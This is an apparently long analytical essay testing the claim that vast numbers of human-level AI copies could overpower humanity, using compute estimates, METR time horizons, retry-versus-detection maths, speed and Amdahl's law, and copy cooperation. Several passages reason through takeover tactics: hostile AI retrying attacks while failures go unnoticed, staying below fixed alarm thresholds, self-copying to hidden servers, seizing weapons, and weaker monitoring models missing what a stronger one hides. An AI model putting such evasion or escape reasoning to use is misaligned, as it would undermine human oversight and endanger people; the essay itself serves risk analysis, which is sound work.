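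According to a Russian news report on the same research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the growth covers the year to the second quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to slow. Nvidia's GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of its H200, but the next generation should have only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. The capacity figures are also theoretical. When Epoch AI checked them against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 produced about half as much as calculated.

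More efficient models would also increase the number of copies. By caseymilkweed's figures, the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 fell from about $40 to $0.10 in less than two years. At that rate, software improvements would matter far more than new chips. But developers have used much of the efficiency gains to make their best models better, so the number of copies of the best model has grown more slowly than the number of copies of any given older model.

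### More copies or better ones

Li and Bye found that the chips in their estimate could run billions of agents if developers chose models that need less computing power. Karnofsky says in a footnote that a developer might run fewer, larger copies or a greater number of smaller ones, but that their total productivity should at least match that of several hundred million human-like copies.

That is reasonable for work that divides into easy pieces, since the developer would choose whichever option got more done. It's less reassuring as a general rule, because some tasks need a certain level of skill. A thousand people who can't pick a lock still lack a locksmith's skill as a group, although one of them might get lucky with enough attempts. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam looked at experiments with groups of AI agents and found that more agents could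 solve many problems faster. On harder problems, the benefit of each extra agent shrank very quickly and might disappear. He admits that he would like more experiments to draw on. If he is right, a billion weak copies might be less dangerous than a million good ones.

There could be very few human-level copies at first if, like today's reasoning models, they needed a lot of computing power for each hard task. Suppose the first AI able to replace a top human expert costs $3,000 an hour to run, ten times the expert's pay of $300 an hour. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $5.7 million an hour, which would run about 1,900 copies if all of it went to them.

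$5.7 million ÷ $3,000 ≈ 1,900 copies

Running without a break, the copies would do the work of about 5,700 people if OpenAI devoted its entire computing budget to them. That is enough to speed up a research programme but nowhere near enough to rival humanity. The tenfold assumption is only an illustration. Each copy could at first need more computing power than that, and doubling the requirement would halve the number of copies.

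If the cost of running the first human-level AI fell as fast as it did for GPT-4, the same budget would run about 760,000 copies within two years, and copies that worked on AI research might shorten that time. But GPT-4 is a favourable example, and the cost of long reasoning may fall more slowly. People would have little time to prepare if a very large number of copies could run within months of the first human-level AI, but they might have a lot if it took several years.

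By the time human-level copies became cheap to run, the developer could probably spend $3,000 an hour on something much better than a human expert. A world with millions of ordinary copies might also contain a few thousand that were far above human level. Large numbers and superior intelligence would then arrive together, so the case Karnofsky describes, in which AI's advantage comes from numbers alone, would be less likely than estimates of the number of copies suggest.

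AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times the speed of human thought. That is as much thinking as 50 million people would do if they never slept. The forecast depends on large efficiency gains during 2027 and on chips specialised for running models.

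### A count of running agents

At least one AI developer has published a count of the agents it was running. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic released the count that September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, its proposal for what AI companies should tell the public about their work.

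These 30,000 agents are thousands of times fewer than the hundreds of millions in Karnofsky's argument, but a shortage of chips doesn't explain the difference. If each agent wrote 35 tokens a second continuously, together they would produce about a million tokens a second. At Epoch AI's rate for long inputs, about 7,300 Blackwell chips could produce that many with Kimi K2.6. Anthropic's own models probably need more chips, but at the end of 2025 the company already had computing power equal to 1.19 million H100s. Most of it was presumably used to train models, run experiments or serve customers, and the count excludes customers' agents.

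An agent may do more or less work than one person. Writing continuously at 35 tokens a second, it would produce about 3 million tokens a day. METR equates a person's working day with 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so each agent would do the work of between 0.4 and nearly 4 people. The 30,000 agents would then do the work of 11,000 to 110,000 people on the tasks they can do, or less if they spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that all the leading AI developers combined had about 10,000 staff.

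## Does an AI copy count as a worker if its abilities are uneven and unreliable?

Estimates of digital workers, such as Epoch AI's 7 million, cover only tasks that AI can already do. A million copies of a system that writes excellent software but can't count the objects in a picture are not equivalent to a million remote workers. The copies may also be unreliable, and a long plan can fail at any step.

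Karnofsky's argument counts a copy as a worker by definition, so strictly speaking, uneven and unreliable abilities don't affect it. But Aguirre is probably right that AI won't match people evenly, and companies will run uneven systems in large numbers long before their weakest skills reach the human level. So it matters how much the gaps and failures should reduce the count of workers.

### How long a task can AI finish?

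METR usually measures AI ability by time horizon. It runs an AI agent several times on each of its tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time skilled people needed. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent spends on it.

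A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

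The longest time horizons are very uncertain. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported the new results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

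### Why long tasks fail

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. He showed that agents in METR's early data failed at a roughly constant rate for each minute of human work in the task, as would be expected if a task consisted of many steps in a row and a mistake at any of them ruined the result. At a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

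If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t ÷ T. The horizon for any other success rate p is then:

T × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

By this calculation, an agent's 80 per cent horizon is 0.32 times as long as its 50 per cent horizon, and its 99 per cent horizon is about one seventieth as long. An agent that could do 16-hour tasks half the time could do only 14-minute tasks with 99 per cent reliability.

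The measured 80% horizons are even shorter than Ord's formula predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula predicts 19 minutes and METR measured 15. For Opus 4.5 it predicts 93 minutes, over three times the measured 27. For Mythos Preview it predicts at least five hours, and METR measured about four. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20 per cent longer, and it couldn't rule out 50 per cent. That might close the gap for Sonnet and Mythos Preview but not for Opus 4.5.

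Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. A later analysis by Gus Hamilton added a second number, k, to the formula, making the chance of success 0.5 raised to the power (t ÷ T)^k. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as a task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the best-fitting k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. With the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and fewer on longer ones.

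These differences become very large over a long plan. Suppose a worker has a 50% horizon of one working week and gets a single attempt at each task. The formula gives the following chances of success.

| Assumption | One-day task | Four-week task | Fifty-week task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 87% | 6% | about 1 in a quadrillion |
| AI agents (k = 0.6) | 77% | 20% | about 1 in 1,400 |
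| People (k = 0.37) | 68% | 31% | 5% |

Nobody has tested anything close to fifty weeks, so the last column shows only how much depends on the shape of the curve. People's results also show that a worker needn't be perfect to be useful. In the data Ord used, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than a fifth of the time at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would predict less than 1 per cent at 12 hours, since that is eight half-lives. (Ord's paper gives 6.25 per cent, the figure for four half-lives.) He suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, although mixing people of different ability into one curve could produce the same pattern.

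A mixture of tasks could similarly make the curve for AI misleading. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of all tasks and fails at a constant rate as it works on the others. It will fail nearly all the very long tasks in the second group, so its overall success rate will level off as tasks get longer, even though the agent never becomes more reliable as it works. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can't distinguish such a mixture from a failure rate that really falls during a task.

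Running the same task repeatedly provides better evidence, because it shows whether the AI keeps failing the same tasks. When Zhao reanalysed METR's data this way, he found no sign that the failure rate falls within a task. For five of the best models in the older data, the results suggested that it rises, either because mistakes build up as the agent works or because the difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need. These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that long tasks vary no more in difficulty than short ones. In the newer data, the results also changed with how METR had estimated the human times.

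So the middle row of the table could be a poor guide to a year-long plan. The plan's odds could be much better than that if the work suits the AI, or close to zero if the plan requires something the AI does badly.

High reliability may still follow ability within a few years. If the failure rate is constant, an agent's 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after its 50% horizon does, or about ten if k is 0.6. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay is roughly two to three years. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

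### Tests and real jobs

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a program can check the answers. METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can replace eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

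Horizons can be very different in other kinds of work. Using the same method, METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require viewing and operating a computer screen. An AI could be a good remote worker even if it were bad at making coffee, but it would do poorly at many remote jobs if it struggled to use a screen.

OpenAI's records of its own research give some idea of how well AI does a real job. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, between March and October 2026 the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 35 per cent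 of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

On these figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research was probably two or three hours in October, far below the working week in METR's new results. Naam finds a similar gap at an 80% success rate. He calculates that agents succeed that often on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from general capability scores are more than 30 times as long. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

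Part of this gap arises because the sources measure time differently. Naam says that an expert in a field might do one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the general programmers whom METR times, so a task that METR counts as an hour could take an expert only a few minutes. That still leaves a three- to fourfold gap, which could come from unclear instructions, unfamiliar code and the other complications of a real workplace. The company records are better evidence of whether a copy can replace an employee, though they cover only AI research and only the tasks that staff chose to give to agents.

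AI does particularly badly when answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning a takeover would involve many hard-to-check judgements, such as whom to trust, how much the other side knew and when to act.

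### Trying again

With many copies, an AI doesn't have to succeed on its first attempt. Several copies could try the same task, and a checker, which might be a program or another copy, could pick out the attempt that worked. If each copy has an independent 50 per cent chance, ten attempts give:

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

But if all ten copies make the same mistake on the same tasks, which is called correlated failure, they succeed 50 per cent of the time, no more often than one copy would.

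Current models are somewhere between these extremes. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has an even chance of success, allowing ten attempts per task would raise the model's overall success rate from 50% to about 67%.

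A wider set of METR's results shows the same tendency. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task. They found that 83 per cent of these sets were all successes or all failures, compared with the about 60 per cent expected if each run had succeeded or failed independently at the rate METR's method predicts.

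This agreement makes additional attempts less useful, but it makes a copy a more dependable worker. Zhao describes an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that counted a task as done only if the agent succeeded in all four of four attempts. That shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, whereas Ord's constant failure rate would have shortened it by a factor of four. Much of what looks like unreliability is therefore unevenness. An agent with a 50% success rate may be good at half its tasks and bad at the rest, and whoever assigns the work can learn which tasks it does well.

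An agent that "always fails" a task might still succeed occasionally, because METR usually runs each task only six times. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of success would fail all six attempts about 94 per cent of the time, but a thousand independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. A large population of copies could therefore solve some problems that look impossible in METR's tests, provided that their attempts really differed and there was a way to recognise the right answer.

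Recognising a successful attempt is easy when the task is to make a program run or open a lock. It is much harder when good attempts are rare and the checker is imperfect. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is good, and the checker approves every good attempt but also 1 per cent of the bad ones. About 91 per cent of the attempts it approves will be bad. If the checker is another copy of the same model, it may also make the same mistakes it is supposed to catch.

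How much unreliability reduces the worker count depends largely on whether successful attempts are easy to identify. If one attempt in ten succeeds and a quick test can identify it, finishing a task takes about ten times as many tokens, so 7 million digital workers do the work of about 700,000 reliable ones. Without such a test, adding copies produces more answers but doesn't show which of them to use.

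Spending more on the same AI can also bring poor returns, even with a good test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved many times. Each could spend up to $10,000 per run. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 for each 1 per cent, and that human work was better value once the budget passed a threshold between zero and $3,300, depending on the model. Both estimates are rough, and newer models may do better.

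### When failure has a cost

Retrying is less useful in a conflict because a failed attempt can alert the defender. METR's tests provide little evidence about this. METR acknowledges, in a passage that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, that its tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, and that very few of them punish mistakes.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defender notices each failure with probability d and then stops the whole campaign. If the AI can keep trying until it either succeeds or gets caught, its chance of eventual success is:

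p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

If the AI has a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt and the defender has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each failure, the AI eventually succeeds 92 per cent of the time. This falls to 18 per cent if the defender notices half the failures. If the defender notices every failure, it falls to 10 per cent, the same as for a single attempt, and even a billion copies would not raise the AI's chance of success.

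Different parts of a takeover would fall at different points on this scale. A failed login looks like countless others. An AI could also test an attack on its own copy of a program without anyone knowing, but it couldn't practise on the real staff of a power station. A failed attempt to seize a weapon would probably be the last, unless the defenders misunderstood what had happened. If the copies made all their attempts at once, the defenders would have less time to react, but a mistake shared by all the copies would make every attempt fail.

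High reliability matters most for the few steps that an AI could neither rehearse nor retry. It could often manage with a much lower success rate when finding software flaws, earning money or doing routine research.

### Strengths as well as gaps

An AI at the human level on average would still be far better than people at some things. Epoch AI expects future systems to do tasks that no human could. A takeover would depend on some skills more than others, so copies of an AI that was unusually good at hacking might be more dangerous than the same number of ordinary remote workers, even if the copies failed at many office jobs.

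The tasks on which METR finds long horizons are not reassuring, because they could help Karnofsky's AI population get two of the things it needs most. Software engineering and machine learning could help copies find ways to run more copies, and cybersecurity could help them obtain hardware. But if the AI won because it could hack better than any person, its victory would depend partly on superhuman ability, so it would be weaker evidence that numbers and speed are enough.

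If a plan needs something that no copy can do, the AI must avoid that step, learn the skill or get people to do it, however strong the copies are in other areas. It could hire people, as Karnofsky imagines, and most wouldn't need to know what the work was for. But it might need many of them. If AI did nine tenths of the work and people did the rest, 7 million digital workers would need nearly 800,000 people, any of whom might become suspicious or leave. If people had to do only one hundredth of the work, 7 million digital workers would need about 70,000 people, and 70,000 digital workers would need about 700.

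## How much does speed help in a conflict?

A small population of AI copies might make up for its size by working faster than people. In a conflict, speed could help beyond the extra work it produces, because the faster side can act before the slower side understands what is happening.

People mean several things when they call AI fast. Serial speed is how quickly one instance can complete steps that must be done in order, and a race through such steps depends mainly on it. An instance can also work without rest, so it gets more done in a week than a person who works at the same pace but stops at night. And a large population can do many things at once, such as testing ten thousand networks in the time one instance needs to test one.

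### How fast is one copy?

Epoch AI puts human thought at 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 8 tokens a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second therefore produces text about 12 times as fast as a person thinks.

But in METR's tests, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At 100 tokens a second, that gives:

100,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000 seconds ≈ 17 minutes

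1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

Measured by finished work, the same model is somewhere between 3.6 times faster than a person and nearly 3 times slower.

Real speeds in 2026 are similar. Two articles from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, give 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 78.1 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 5 also has a fast mode, which runs at about 2.5 times the normal speed. The table assumes that each model uses as many tokens as GPT-5 did.

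| Model | Tokens a second | Compared with human thought | One-hour task, 100,000 tokens | One-hour task, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 6 times faster | 32 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 9 times faster | 21 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 16 times faster | 13 minutes | 2.1 hours |

Newer models may need fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found in September that GPT-6 Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in its index of coding ability. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the slow end of the range is too pessimistic, at least for cybersecurity. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in one set on every attempt,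 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that each task would take an expert at least eight hours. A copy running at 100 tokens a second would probably have beaten the expert even if it had used the full limit, which would take just under seven hours. At the normal speed of Opus 5, using the full limit would take 13 hours. AISI has timed few people on these long tasks, so the comparison is rough.

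Writing speed also doesn't include the time an agent spends waiting for programs to run or processing its instructions and files before it can write anything. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* found that this processing takes longer as the text grows. For the GPT-5.6 models, each additional block of text added more delay than the last, while for the Claude models each block added nearly the same delay.

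METR also times people who are new to a task, so the human times in these figures are longer than experienced people would need. An attacker would often face engineers who already know their own network and would probably work faster than these figures suggest.

Working without rest adds a more dependable advantage. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. An AI copy that took 2.8 hours to do each task that takes a person one hour would still finish about 60 hours of human work in a week, and one that took 17 minutes would finish about 600. Human organisations can also operate day and night by employing people in shifts, as armies and power stations do, but that costs money, and night-shift staff may not have the authority to take drastic action.

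Current models reach the lower end of Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed only if we compare the words they write with the words a person thinks in the same time. For finished work, a few times human speed is a better guess, and some tasks will be slower.

### Fast copies or many copies

A given set of chips can run more copies of an AI only by running each copy more slowly. Serving many users at once increases the chips' total output, but each additional user slightly slows the others. In Epoch AI's model of a 72-chip rack, adding users beyond about 870 slows each of them down without increasing total output.

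AI 2027 calculates how fast a future model with 10 trillion weights could run on 1,000 specialised chips of a kind forecast for 2027, first with as many copies as possible and then with each copy running as fast as possible. In the first case, each chip's memory has room for 440 copies. The chip has to move about 16 terabytes of data to generate one token for every copy, and it can move 720 terabytes a second, so each copy generates 45 tokens a second. In the second case, the chips work in groups of ten, and each group runs only ten copies. A group has less data to move and ten times a single chip's capacity to move it, so each copy generates 1,350 tokens a second.

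440,000 copies × 45 ≈ 20 million tokens a second

1,000 copies × 1,350 ≈ 1.4 million tokens a second

The fast copies run 30 times as fast as the slow ones, but there are only 1/440 as many, so together they write about 7 per cent as much. Multiplying the largest possible number of copies by the highest possible speed therefore counts the same chips twice.

AI 2027 forecast in April 2025 that a leading company would choose something in between, using 6 per cent of its computing power to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of that year. Those speeds are about 28 and 52 times human speed by Epoch AI's measure of human thought. In July 2025, AI 2027's median date for an AI that could replace the best programmers was pushed back by a year and a half.

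Customers can already pay for speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a service that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times its normal output speed, with no change in ability. OpenAI offers a similar increase for GPT-5.6 Sol. At its launch in February 2026, Anthropic's service cost six times the normal price per token, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). At that price, a fast copy writing continuously would cost 15 times as much per hour as an ordinary one, because it would also use 2.5 times as many tokens. The price has since fallen to double the normal rate, according to claudefa.st, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's programming tool. The budget for 1,000 ordinary copies would now pay for 200 fast ones, which would write half as much in total. Prices include profit, so they are only a rough guide to what the chips could do.

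A hostile AI could run a few fast copies of itself for tasks where it had to act before someone else did, and many more copies at slower speeds for research, earning money and talking to people.

### Acting before the other side responds

In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch recommends showing people a video in which a crowd hardly moves, to convey what a large difference in speed might be like. He then asks them to imagine AI making decisions 10 million times faster than we do, while humans stand around like plants.

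The figure of 10 million is much too high for current AI. It appears to come from comparing how often transistors switch with how often brain cells fire, but a language model needs hundreds of billions of operations to write one token. The video may be closer to the truth. One reader calculated from the frame rates that it ran about 26 times slower than real life, which is close to the speed AI 2027 forecasts for early 2027.

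John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, explained why speed matters by describing conflict as a contest between decision cycles. Each side observes what is happening, works out what it means (which Boyd called orientation), decides what to do, acts, and then starts again. If one side completes the cycle much faster, its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Boyd particularly emphasised orientation, since quick reactions are little use to a pilot who has misread the fight. This is a problem for AI that is poor at judgements it can't check, because a million copies with the same wrong idea of what their opponents know would just act on it sooner.

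Suppose an attack on a network would take skilled humans 20 hours, and the defenders need three hours from the first sign of trouble to notice it, decide what to do and disconnect the affected machines. If that first sign appears as soon as the attack begins, an AI would have to work nearly seven times as fast as the humans to finish in time.

20 hours ÷ 3 hours ≈ 6.7

At 3.6 times human speed, the attack takes five and a half hours and fails, but at 12 times human speed it takes an hour and 40 minutes and succeeds. Working at 50 times human speed would bring no further benefit in this case. If the defenders could respond in 15 minutes, however, the attacker would have to work at 80 times human speed.

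The three hours are invented, but the 20 hours come from an AISI test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take people an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

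These results show that an AI agent can carry out a long attack from start to finish, but they provide little evidence about whether it could act faster than defenders. The agents began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI also measures the runs in tokens rather than hours. Each run had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, which would take over 11 days to write at 100 tokens a second. But the model probably read most of these tokens, which is much quicker than writing them, so the real time, which would matter a great deal to defenders, could have been anything from a few hours to more than a week.

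The flash crash of 6 May 2010 showed what can happen in financial markets when machines act faster than people can decide. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9 per cent below its opening level. Most of the drop took only minutes, and prices had largely recovered within the hour. American regulators traced the start of the crash to a large automated sell order. As prices fell, high-speed trading programs passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth among themselves in 14 seconds.

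The machines acted too fast for people to stop the fall. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted it by pausing trading in the main futures contract for five seconds. People could still undo some of the results, and after the markets closed they cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

### Waiting for people and things

However fast an AI thinks, some parts of its plan will take as long as they always did. A lorry has to arrive, or a bank has to open. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of using many processors, gives the effect on the whole. If a share w of the original time is waiting, and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole operation becomes faster by:

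1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Suppose an operation would take people ten days, including two days of waiting. An AI that did the other eight days' work 50 times faster would finish that work in just under four hours, but it would still have to wait the two days, so the whole operation would be only about 4.6 times faster. Even if the AI did its work instantly, the operation would be only five times faster.

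| Share of the time spent waiting | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 50 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 34 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 14 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.6 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The AI 2027 scenario has a gap like this even in computer research. At one point, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet the company's progress in designing better AI is only four times as fast, because programming isn't the only thing limiting it. If serial speed were the whole explanation, Amdahl's law would imply that the work that took about 22 per cent of the original time hadn't sped up at all. Later in the scenario, 300,000 copies of a better AI think about 50 times as fast as people, and progress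 is also about 50 times as fast. But each copy is already a better AI researcher than any human, so the copies no longer depend on numbers and speed alone.

Readers of Critch's post raised similar objections. One considered a military drone that needs a person's permission before it fires. An AI that took control of the drone could fire without waiting for permission, but the drone would fly no faster. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so making the drone fly 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy. Building factories and weapons involves many more physical delays.

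Other readers pointed out that an AI has to deal with people, who listen and reply at human speed. Having many copies would help, because the AI could hold thousands of conversations at once and drop the ones that were going badly. Thinking faster would also help, because each copy could check facts and consider several replies in what seems to the listener like an ordinary pause. The AI might persuade more people this way, but it couldn't make them decide sooner.

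Amdahl's law applies to the whole length of an operation, but in a conflict some hours matter much more than others. Waiting before anyone suspects anything does the AI little harm, apart from the risk of discovery. It could spend months renting servers and hiring people, and leave only the quick steps for the end. The critical period runs from the first clear sign of an attack to the point where people can no longer undo it. An attack that consists only of commands to computers might involve almost no waiting in that period, while seizing a guarded building or moving equipment would involve a lot.

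### Fast defenders

Defenders can use fast AI too. AISI says AI can strengthen both attackers and defenders, and that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws. If both sides use the same model on similar chips, neither has an advantage in serial speed.

That reply works best for noticing an attack. Software can read every login record as it appears and raise an alarm without anyone's permission. Deciding what to do is harder to speed up. Shutting down a hospital's network because of a false alarm could kill patients, so the hospital will probably want a person to approve any shutdown. If approval takes an hour, the response will take at least an hour, however quickly AI does everything else. An attacker working more than 20 times as fast as a human could finish 20 hours of human work before the hospital responded.

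The hospital could let its AI disconnect machines without asking. But then the hospital's safety would depend on the AI being on its side, and Karnofsky's argument includes the possibility that the defenders' own AI systems join the attack. People would also struggle to check what the defending AI was doing. In AI 2027, humans need several days to double-check what one of the company's AI systems does in a day, so they rely partly on an older and weaker model to supervise it. The older model might miss things the newer one could hide.

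Fixed rules like the five-second trading pause in Chicago raise no question of loyalty, because a simple program has no aims of its own, and they can respond as quickly as any attacker. But they respond only to what their designers expected, and an attacker who knew the rule could try to stay just below its threshold. A more sensitive rule would be harder to evade, but every false alarm would cost money and make people more inclined to switch it off.

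Defenders can also do much of their work before an attack begins, when they are under less time pressure. They could use AI to look for flaws in their own software and write patches. However, a patch doesn't protect an organisation that hasn't installed it. Thousands of organisations may need to test it first, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't finished. If AI made finding flaws 50 times faster for everybody but installation still took weeks, attackers would benefit more than defenders. Organisations could shorten this delay by letting software update automatically, as many phones and browsers already do.

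A fast attack also has to achieve something lasting. If an AI took over a company's computers in ten minutes, the company could still switch off the power and restore its files over the following week, if it had kept copies somewhere the AI couldn't reach. Those ten minutes would matter far more if the AI used them to copy itself to computers that nobody knew about, or to take control of weapons it could use to stop people from cutting the power.

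## Why might copies cooperate better than people do?

A large organisation spends much of its effort getting people to work together. It has to train recruits, pass on what its staff have learned, bargain over pay and check that people do their jobs. It also has to deal with free-riders, who benefit from a shared effort without doing their part. If copies of one AI could avoid most of this work, a million of them might achieve far more than a million equally skilled people. But having identical weights doesn't guarantee that copies can avoid it, and they become less alike as they learn different things.

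### Copying skill

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a Google staffed entirely by AI. The company trains an AI as good as its best engineers and runs a million copies. Spreading the cost of training over all the copies lets it afford a far deeper education for the AI than any employee gets. If the education cost $100 million, each copy's share would be $100. Google could also duplicate a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every change to the company's software. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that AI firms will work roughly like this.

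Copying a model's weights copies only what the model learned in training. A good engineer has general skills but also knows the firm's code, its customers and what went wrong last time. An AI agent that has spent a week on a project holds that kind of knowledge in its notes or its context (the text it currently has in view). A new copy without them has the same general skills but lacks that knowledge of the project.

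The developer can copy the context too. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) proposed a similar method for emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. The operator would save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold, because people lose much of their time to tiredness, boredom and sleep. Language models don't sleep, so their gain would come from preparation. One agent could study a computer network, and a thousand copies could then start with what it had learned.

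However, the same chips can run far fewer copies when each copy has a long context. The reduction should be smaller for copies that start from the same text than for copies serving unrelated customers, because they can share some stored results. Even so, the chips could probably run fewer experienced copies than new ones.

### Pooling what copies learn

Patel expects a central AI to send out specialised copies and reabsorb everything they learn. Developers can attempt this today in several ways, but all of them lose some information.

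The simplest way for copies to pool experience is a shared set of notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents that kept lessons from verdicts and corrections in an external memory, while their weights stayed the same. On a single attempt, an agent using the model Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often as one that could only consult a fixed set of documents. The agents also solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed. Notes gathered by one model helped another, so this method doesn't require copies, and people's own AI systems could use it just as well. An agent still has to find the right note and read it each time, and a false note can mislead every agent that relies on it.

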